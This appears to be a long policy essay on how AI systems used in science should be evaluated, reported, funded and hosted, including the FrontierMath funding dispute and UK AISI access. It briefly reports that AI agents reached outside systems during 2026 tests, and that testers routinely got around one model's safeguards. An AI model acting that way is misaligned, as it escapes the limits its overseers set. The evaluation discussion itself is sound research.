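A standards body can set requirements for the test instead of a score for the system. Paskov and colleagues propose four qualities that evaluations of general-purpose AI should have.

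| Quality | What it means | A practice that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true for the test itself, not a product of faulty method | Choose the sample size in advance and check for contamination |
| External validity | The result also holds outside the test | Have specialists help design tasks, and record how the test differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Keep the code, settings and raw outputs, and release them securely |
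| Portability | Other institutions can run the test on their own equipment | Use shared software that works with any model |

Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity. An evaluation can have some of reproducibility, internal validity and external validity without having all three. If a laboratory scored an agent's readings of scans against a faulty answer key, another laboratory using the same key could reproduce the result, and both would be wrong. If the key were correct but all the scans came from one new machine, the result could be internally valid and still not apply to scans from an older machine.

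The qualities can also conflict. Publishing every task would make a test easy to reproduce, but it would let the answers into training data. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend secure release, for example to approved evaluators. Using the same prompt for every system makes results easier to reproduce, but it may underestimate how well a system would perform for staff who have learned to write the instructions it needs.

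Some of these ideas are now in official rules. According to NAAIMES, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. NAAIMES doesn't list portability among the requirements, but universities would find it particularly useful, because they can share the cost of a test only if they can all run it.

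### Where the EU AI Act's research exemption ends

The exemption for science in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is narrower than many researchers might expect. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems or models, or their output, if they were developed and put into service specifically for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development of AI before it is sold or put into use, but this does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

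Four cases show where the limits lie for the neuroimaging group:

- If the group builds a model only to study how brains age, Article 2(6) exempts it.
- If the group uses a general assistant such as Claude, the exemption doesn't apply, because Anthropic did not develop Claude solely for research. Recital 25, which explains the Act's purpose, says that other AI systems used in research remain subject to the rules.
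- If the group turns its own model into a commercial product, the Act can apply once the product goes on sale.
- If a hospital uses the model to help diagnose patients, research is no longer the sole purpose. The software would probably also count as a medical device, which can bring it under the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

In the second case, the Act places little practical burden on the group. It puts most duties for a general-purpose model on the company that provides it, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary scientific analysis. As Paskov and colleagues explain, the Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose systemic, or large-scale, risks. A company could meet that requirement without finding out whether its model draws correct conclusions from Alzheimer's data. Universities, funders and journals will therefore have to make most of the rules on scientific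 accuracy.

### What reporting checklists ask for

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and 17 colleagues published REFORMS, a checklist for research that uses machine learning. It has 32 questions in eight groups, from the goals of the study to the limits of its conclusions. Authors must explain, among other things, how they kept test data separate from training data, how they measured uncertainty, and which people or situations their claims apply to.

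Questions like these might have exposed the leakage in the civil war research, because the researchers would have had to describe how they filled gaps in their data. But REFORMS suits models that researchers train themselves. A group using a company's model cannot say whether the test material was in the training data. It would have to answer "unknown", which would at least warn readers. The checklist also has no obvious place for some facts that matter when researchers use an agent, such as how often a person corrected it.

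Medical researchers have more specialised lists. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials. Authors must give the version of the AI system, explain how they dealt with poor-quality input, describe how the output affected decisions, and say whether others can obtain the system. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, covers language models in health care and has 19 main items with 50 sub-items. Its developers plan to keep revising it as the technology changes.

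### Do authors comply, and does it help?

Compliance varies widely. In 2024 Alexander Martindale and colleagues checked 65 randomised trials of AI in health care and found that the typical trial reported 90% of the items CONSORT-AI requires. That is a good result, but trial reports often left out the algorithm's version and how others could obtain the algorithm. Without the version, a reader cannot tell whether the result applies to the product now on sale. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

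Studies that develop prediction models are reported much less completely. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 such studies that used machine learning, and the typical one reported 39% of the items in TRIPOD, an older checklist for prediction research. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for clinical trials, because the checklists differ and trials already face stricter rules than most research.

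A requirement by itself may change little. In an experiment published in 2019, Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* to two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete the ARRIVE reporting checklist. No paper in either group complied fully, and reporting clearly improved on only one item, how the animals were kept, with 74% of papers complying in the checklist group and 52% in the other.

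Nature's journals had somewhat more success with a shorter set of priorities. After they introduced a mandatory checklist in 2013, the share of their animal studies that reported all four main safeguards against bias rose from zero to only about 16%, with no such rise in similar papers from other publishers. This was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at the journals may have contributed.

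All these studies measured what authors wrote. They did not test whether checklists make findings more likely to be correct, and there seems to be no such evidence for REFORMS either. The case for a reporting rule is that readers cannot judge or repeat an evaluation without knowing what the evaluators did. This justifies requiring evaluators to report a few facts, but not claiming that a completed form makes a result reliable.

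### What journals can enforce

Journals can set reporting requirements before publication, but editors have limited time. Journals should therefore begin with requirements that an editorial assistant can check in minutes, such as whether the paper names the model version, the harness, the dates of the runs and the number of attempts. The submission form could include a field for each item, and the system could reject any manuscript that leaves one empty. Reviewers could then focus on whether the tasks suited the claim.

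Authors can still fill in a field incorrectly, so journals should check some papers more closely. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose team examines authors' data and code before publication. A similar team could take a random sample of papers that depend on AI, compare the reported numbers with the logs and rerun part of the analysis. This would catch invented or miscopied results, but not most mistakes of judgment. In the NIBench study, experts rejected conclusions even when the code ran without errors.

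Journals should require more disclosure when a paper relies more heavily on an AI system. An author who used an assistant to correct grammar should only have to say so. If an agent chose the analysis or wrote the conclusions, the journal should require the full logs, with patients' details removed. If journals required full logs for every use, authors would spend hours documenting trivial uses and probably become careless about the serious ones.

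### Fix the rules now or wait?

If a paper from 2026 doesn't name the model version, a reader in 2028 may have no way to find it out. A short reporting rule adopted now would prevent this with very little effort. Amironesei and Dunietz say that many interested parties, most notably in industry, have told NIST that standard documentation would save time and effort for its writers and readers. Companies may also support it because they prefer voluntary standards to legal duties, but the practical benefit is plausible.

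Detailed rules can become obsolete before people have learned to follow them. A rule written in late 2025 requiring a score on SWE-bench Verified would have needed changing twice in 2026, after OpenAI rejected that benchmark and then the replacement it had recommended. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and several generations of models would come out in that time.

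ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, first appeared in 1999 and has needed only two revisions, in 2005 and 2017. It has lasted because it requires a laboratory to show that its chosen method works, state the uncertainty and keep records, without prescribing how to run a particular test, such as measuring lead in water. Rules for AI evaluation could set similar general requirements and put benchmarks, prompts and software settings in an annex that expires after a year.

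Reporting rules can go out of date too, if they are too specific. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, but users can't change it on some newer models. A form with a field for "all settings changed from the default" would still work. Numbering each edition of the rules, as the Network recommends for evaluations, would let readers see which requirements applied to a paper.

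Paskov and colleagues propose that a taskforce of vetted independent researchers make the revisions, working within either the scientific panel or the advisory forum that the AI Act created. That would suit rules for general-purpose models, but the taskforce would need working scientists from many fields to write good rules for research.

### A one-page report

A short form could contain most of what a journal, funder or neighbouring laboratory needs. It begins with the decision that the evaluation will inform, because that is where the French institute in the Network advises evaluators with limited resources to start, according to UK AISI. In the invented example below, a soil-science group wants an AI system to copy carbon measurements from published papers into a database.

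| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the system may extract measurements without staff checking every paper |
| System | Model A, version of 3 September 2026, run through the developer's service; harness version 2.1; reads PDF files; no web access; default settings |
| Tasks | 120 papers in English, chosen at random from 900 that the group had already processed |
| Correct answers | Two people extracted the data separately and settled differences; never published |
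| Contamination | The papers may be in the training data; the group's database is not online |
| Tuning | Instructions adjusted on 15 other papers, then fixed |
| Scoring rule | A paper counts as correct only if all five required values match |
| Pass mark | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 80%; fixed on 1 October, before the test |
| Main result | 108 of 120 correct (90%); 95% interval 83% to 94% |
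| Repeated runs | 108, 106 and 109 correct; 98 papers correct in all three |
| Serious errors | Wrong unit in 2 of 120 papers (1.7%); 95% interval 0.5% to 5.9% |
| Comparison | One experienced person working alone got 112 of 120 correct |
| Human help | None during the runs |
| Cost | $108 for three runs; 34 hours of staff time |
| Not tested | Scanned papers from before 1990; papers in other languages; the effect of errors on later analyses |
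| Evaluator | The university's research computing team; no financial interest in the developer |
| Decision taken | Permitted for recent papers in English; staff check every unit and all values in a random 10% of papers |
| Expiry | 31 October 2027, or when the model, harness or instructions change |
| Records | Logs and scores available on request; test papers and answers kept private |

The system met its pass mark, but the repeated runs and serious errors changed the group's decision. A wrong unit can make a measurement a thousand times too large, and the test could not rule out such errors in nearly 6% of papers, so the group kept a person checking units. Because 22 papers failed at least once in three runs, staff also still check a random sample of complete entries.

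Another group working with recent papers in English could rely on much of this page and run only a short test of its own. A group working from scanned German reports would know before paying for a licence that it could not rely on the page in this way. If the developer replaces Model A in March, the group that issued the page can run the same 120 papers again and issue a second page, as long as the answers have stayed private.

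## Who should run the tests, and who should pay?

A soil-science group can fill in a one-page report on its own use of an AI system, but it cannot keep a benchmark current for its whole field and is unlikely to get access to a new model before release. A standing programme needs a larger host, which could be a national institute, a community of scientists, an independent non-profit, a consortium of research funders, or the developers themselves.

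### Five possible hosts

The table rates each kind of host on the record of real bodies.

| Host | Access to models | Scientific expertise | Independence | Stability of money | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute (UK AI Security Institute, NIST) | Early, but voluntary | Strong in security, borrowed elsewhere | From developers, but not from ministers | Good, but duties change | Fast once it has access |
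| Community of scientists (CASP) | Only what developers enter | Very strong | Strong | Weak | Slow |
| Non-profit (Epoch AI) | Early, by agreement | Good where it can pay experts | Depends on its contracts | Depends on a few donors | Fast |
| Consortium of funders (Europe PMC, cOAlition S) | Untested | Hired | From developers, but not from its own programmes | Good | Slow |
| Developer (OpenAI) | Complete | Strong in AI, mixed elsewhere | None | Good while tests help sales | Fastest |

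The UK government's AI Security Institute often receives models for testing before release. Its scientists concentrate on security, and NIST's AITE programme relies on research groups for data from other fields. Neither body needs developers' money, but their governments may want other things from the same companies. In 2025 the UK signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services as well as safety. Political priorities also shift, and the US testing centre has had three names since 2023.

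CASP can draw on specialists from dozens of laboratories, but it runs once every two years and can test only the systems that developers choose to enter. Google DeepMind did not enter in 2022, and in 2025 CASP needed an emergency gift from the company.

Epoch AI works much faster. It ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on a new benchmark and published the results on 1 September 2026. It relies heavily on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and about $11.9 million in the 19 months before.

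No consortium of funders seems to run tests of AI systems yet, so those entries are based on other work. More than 30 funders jointly pay for Europe PMC, a free database of life-science papers that has run since 2007, and they hire a bioinformatics institute to operate it. Funders can take time to agree. In 2018 a group of funders called cOAlition S announced open-access rules for 2020, then postponed them by a year. Funders may also be reluctant to publish bad news about programmes they have promoted.

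OpenAI can test its own models at any stage and publish on launch day. It also chooses which results to show, and it changed several of Astra's published scores after the launch.

### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath problems

A non-profit that takes a developer's money may have to accept limits on what it can disclose, as Epoch AI did with its FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and received the solutions to most of them. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder.

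Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, when the previous best was 2%. By then Epoch AI had permission to disclose the funding, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

That became public in January 2025, after criticism on the forum LessWrong. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Outsiders could not check whether it had kept that promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he admitted Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness, particularly with the mathematicians.

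Epoch AI promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start. It also announced a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not a held-out set, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, just as Epoch AI could. He added that OpenAI's rivals could not see the questions.

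Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3, but he was wrong about that. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and measured about 10%. OpenAI may have scored higher because it used a stronger harness, more computing or different problems, and the released model was not the one it had tested in December, so the gap does not prove that the company misreported its result. But for four months the only available figure came from the company that had paid for the test.

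Romer's point about the questions was sound, though Epoch AI protected the hardest tier of the benchmark better than the easier ones. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. In the easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 questions and 237 of the solutions.

Epoch AI can therefore compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI holds with its scores on the rest. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of OpenAI's share and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

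This is mildly reassuring, since training on the solutions should have raised the scores on OpenAI's share in both parts. But the easier tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of OpenAI's.

Epoch AI has since changed how it pays for benchmarks. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the pilot of a collection of unsolved problems that Epoch AI released in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI alone owns the collection and sells anyone access to the programs that check solutions. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

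Selling access to everyone is fairer than selling it to one buyer, but Epoch AI still earns money from a company it tests. A buyer could also check thousands of attempts in private and announce only the ones that passed.

### What the UK AI Security Institute can see, and what it can publish

The UK government set up the institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that, among the major companies, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access.

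Access has improved since then. In late 2024 the institute and its US counterpart published pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 OpenAI said it had also given the UK institute access to unreleased safeguards, to the private reasoning of its safety monitors, and to versions of models trained to answer requests they would normally refuse. A university department would have little chance of getting any of this.

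In 2024 the institute said it would release only selected results, withhold proprietary and security-sensitive information, and keep details of its methods confidential so developers could not prepare for the tests. That May it reported results for five models, identified only by colours. Several had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training, but a chemist who read the report could not tell which model to use.

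The institute can reasonably withhold dangerous questions, but withholding the models' names seems mainly to protect the companies. It has named models in later reports, and it has also published unflattering findings, such as that testers could routinely get around the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its access contracts do not appear to be public, though, so readers cannot tell whether a company could have had a finding removed.

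Most scientific tests would need much less secrecy. UK AISI summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators explain their aims and methods as fully as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as weapons-related data and ways around safeguards. Under that rule, the host of a neuroimaging test could publish almost everything except the tasks it planned to reuse.

The institute's remit is security, so it is unlikely to take on neuroimaging itself. It could still help a scientific programme negotiate early access. It also gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, which Epoch AI used to build the agent for its newest mathematics benchmark.

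European law offers a stronger route to access. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act allows general-purpose models to be evaluated by the provider, the EU's AI Office, and independent experts acting for that office. But the office's powers concern compliance and large-scale risks, so it could not use them just to find out how well a model analyses brain scans.

### Safeguards and what each prevents

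A host that holds the held-out tasks can prevent a developer from training on the answers, but only if it keeps the questions secret too. Whenever the host tests a model online, the questions pass through the developer's servers, so the contract must forbid the developer from keeping them.

When companies pool their money, no single company can gain control by threatening to withdraw. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency each pay about half of its core budget. In 2000 it reanalysed two studies that industry had disputed and largely confirmed their link between fine particles and early death. The public half of the funding matters because pooling alone would not protect a finding that every company disliked.

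Rotating the assessors prevents one group's tastes or friendships from influencing the results year after year. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change after five years. Törnberg warns that promoting evaluators based on past performance can concentrate power among those already established. Replacing about a third of the assessors each year would limit this while keeping the experience of the rest.

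Disclosing conflicts of interest lets people decide whether to take part and how far to trust a result, though it does not remove the conflicts. Disclosure has to come early enough for people to act on it. The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath could have refused if they had known in time that the work was for OpenAI.

Pre-registered scoring prevents a host from changing the rules after seeing who benefits. A hard case arose when Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI systems 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 per attempt. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so their software calculated the model's costs at about half the eventual rate and let it exceed the limit.

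Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. The model's score was therefore 2 out of 68 instead of 3, even though the uncounted result was probably the most newsworthy.

A right to publish prevents a company from suppressing a bad result. METR did not fully have that right when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A better contract would give the company two weeks to point out errors and security risks, let the host make the final decision on what to publish, and require the host to list whatever it withheld.

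In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems while being tested, so every host also needs a secure environment, such as the separate containers without network access that Epoch AI uses.

### A rough budget

Suppose a programme tests 12 new AI systems a year in each of three scientific fields.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 people at $220,000 each | $2,640,000 |
| Regular tests | 12 systems × 3 fields × $20,000 | $720,000 |
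| Studies with repeated attempts | 2 at $220,000 | $440,000 |
| New tasks | 300 tasks × 10 expert hours × $100 | $300,000 |
| Expert grading | 100 reviews × 10 hours × $100 | $100,000 |
| Comparison with people | 3 fields × $70,000 | $210,000 |
| Security, storage and outside audit | A guess | $300,000 |
| Contingency | 20% of the above | $942,000 |
| **Total** | | **$5,652,000** |

The staff cost comes from the study of TREC, which put the yearly cost of a company's search researcher at about $146,000 in 2009. US prices have risen by roughly half since then. The number of staff, the hours per task and review, and the $100 hourly rate are assumptions.

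The computing figures come from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). One benchmark run with GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought the totals to five solved problems and more than $220,000. The average cost per solved problem therefore rose from about $10,000 to at least $44,000, so the budget includes only two such studies.

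Even the $20,000 figure may be too low. It matches what the run would have cost if every attempt had stopped at $300, but because of the pricing problem, most attempts used $545 to $572, so the run must have used about $37,000. If every regular test cost that much, the programme would cost about $6.4 million. But some tests are much cheaper, including Terminal-Bench-Science at about $5,000 per result.

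The grading estimate is based on First Proof, a mathematics project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe. In that project, 30 referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each submission. For the comparison with people, Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant for a tournament of human mathematicians and some further testing of models.

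The budget leaves out uplift trials. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. At $30 an hour, that time would cost more than $660,000, excluding staff and laboratories.

The total is almost nine times CASP's former yearly grant, mainly because others pay most of CASP's costs. It is only about 0.1% of the $5 billion announced for the Genesis Mission.

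Public funders should pay for the staff, tasks and grading, preferably for five years at a time, because that work has to continue even when a company dislikes a result. Developers could contribute to a pool for computing, which makes up about a quarter of the cost before contingency. If a developer withdrew, the others or a charity could fill the gap. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, about half of what this programme would need.

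No host in the first table is strong on every criterion, so dividing the work would probably be best. A non-profit or university centre could run the tests, with working scientists choosing the tasks. A consortium of funders could provide the money, and a national institute could help obtain models early.

### Why there should be several evaluators

Even a well-protected host can choose a test that gives the wrong impression. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 3% on the Erdős problems. Someone who saw only one of these scores might think that AI had mastered research mathematics, or that it was nearly useless there.

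Unlike FrontierMath's problems, the Erdős problems had no known solution, and a system had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Writing a proof in Lean can add a lot of work. For an earlier Erdős problem, an AI-generated proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

First Proof falls between the two. Its problems came from mathematicians' unpublished research, and referees graded proofs written in ordinary language. At least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems in the second round. A single official test would not have shown these differences.

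Competition between evaluators can also lower standards if developers choose who tests their systems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. A funder could avoid this by assigning two evaluators to each important system. Both would run a small set of common tasks, to check whether their methods gave similar results, and then run tests of their own.

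Recent proposals for institutions built around autonomous research also emphasize variety among reviewers. Törnberg would draw reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and record each reviewer's judgment before they saw the others'. He would also require operators of research agents to earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers, and let authors appeal to an independent body.

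In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) worry that research groups will lose their variety of methods when they all consult the same models. They want funders to support unusual methods, independent rebuilding of systems, and replication by researchers trying to prove a result wrong.

These proposals are plausible but largely untested. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents that uses several of his rules, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no results. Some of Jimenez's co-authors built Denario, a research system made up of several agents, so they have an interest in how institutions receive such systems. Törnberg suggests giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the research they produce. A funder should run such trials before requiring a whole field to adopt one set of rules.

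### Objections to central evaluation

A prominent test can narrow a field by drawing researchers towards whatever it measures. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, credit CASP with focusing a community on one important problem, but they also show how a measure can fail to capture the aim of science, citing a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's law of gravitation. If a central programme rewarded only accurate predictions, researchers would have less reason to look for explanations.

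Having several evaluators reduces this danger, and so does making every test compete for renewal, as TREC's tracks do. Neither removes it in a small field that can afford only one test, but such a field could at least set aside part of the budget for tasks proposed by people who think the main test is wrong.

Most of the delay at CASP and the standards bodies comes from getting people to agree on a method. Their record gives sceptics good reason to doubt that institutions can keep up with AI, but a host does not have to agree on a new method for every model. Epoch AI fixed its list of Erdős problems in August 2026 and published results for five models by 1 September. A committee could review the measures once a year while permanent staff tested each new model within days.

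Keeping the tasks fresh is harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. To avoid contamination, Epoch AI would have to compare later models only on the remaining problems. This is why the budget above pays for 300 new tasks a year.

Tests can also become targets, as journal impact factors did. This matters least when the tasks are worth doing for their own sake. A company that trains a model to solve open Erdős problems will produce some new mathematics, even if it only wants a better score. The danger is greater when a test stands in for real work, as multiple-choice questions do. The host of such a test needs new private tasks and more than one measure.

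Cost could shut poorer countries out of testing. A laboratory in Nairobi, for example, is unlikely to have $20,000 to test each new model. Channing and Ghosh argue that unequal access to computing already concentrates power in privileged institutions. Membership in the international network of government AI institutes is also uneven. Kenya is the only African member, and no country in Latin America or South Asia belongs.

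Such a laboratory could not run the tests itself, so it might gain more than a rich one from a central programme that published its results for free. But the results would have to apply to its work, and an AI system that handles European soil data well may do badly with Kenyan data. A tenth of the budget above would pay for 28 runs a year on tasks from countries that existing tests cover poorly. Scientists in those countries should choose the tasks, because they know which soils, crops and diseases are missing.
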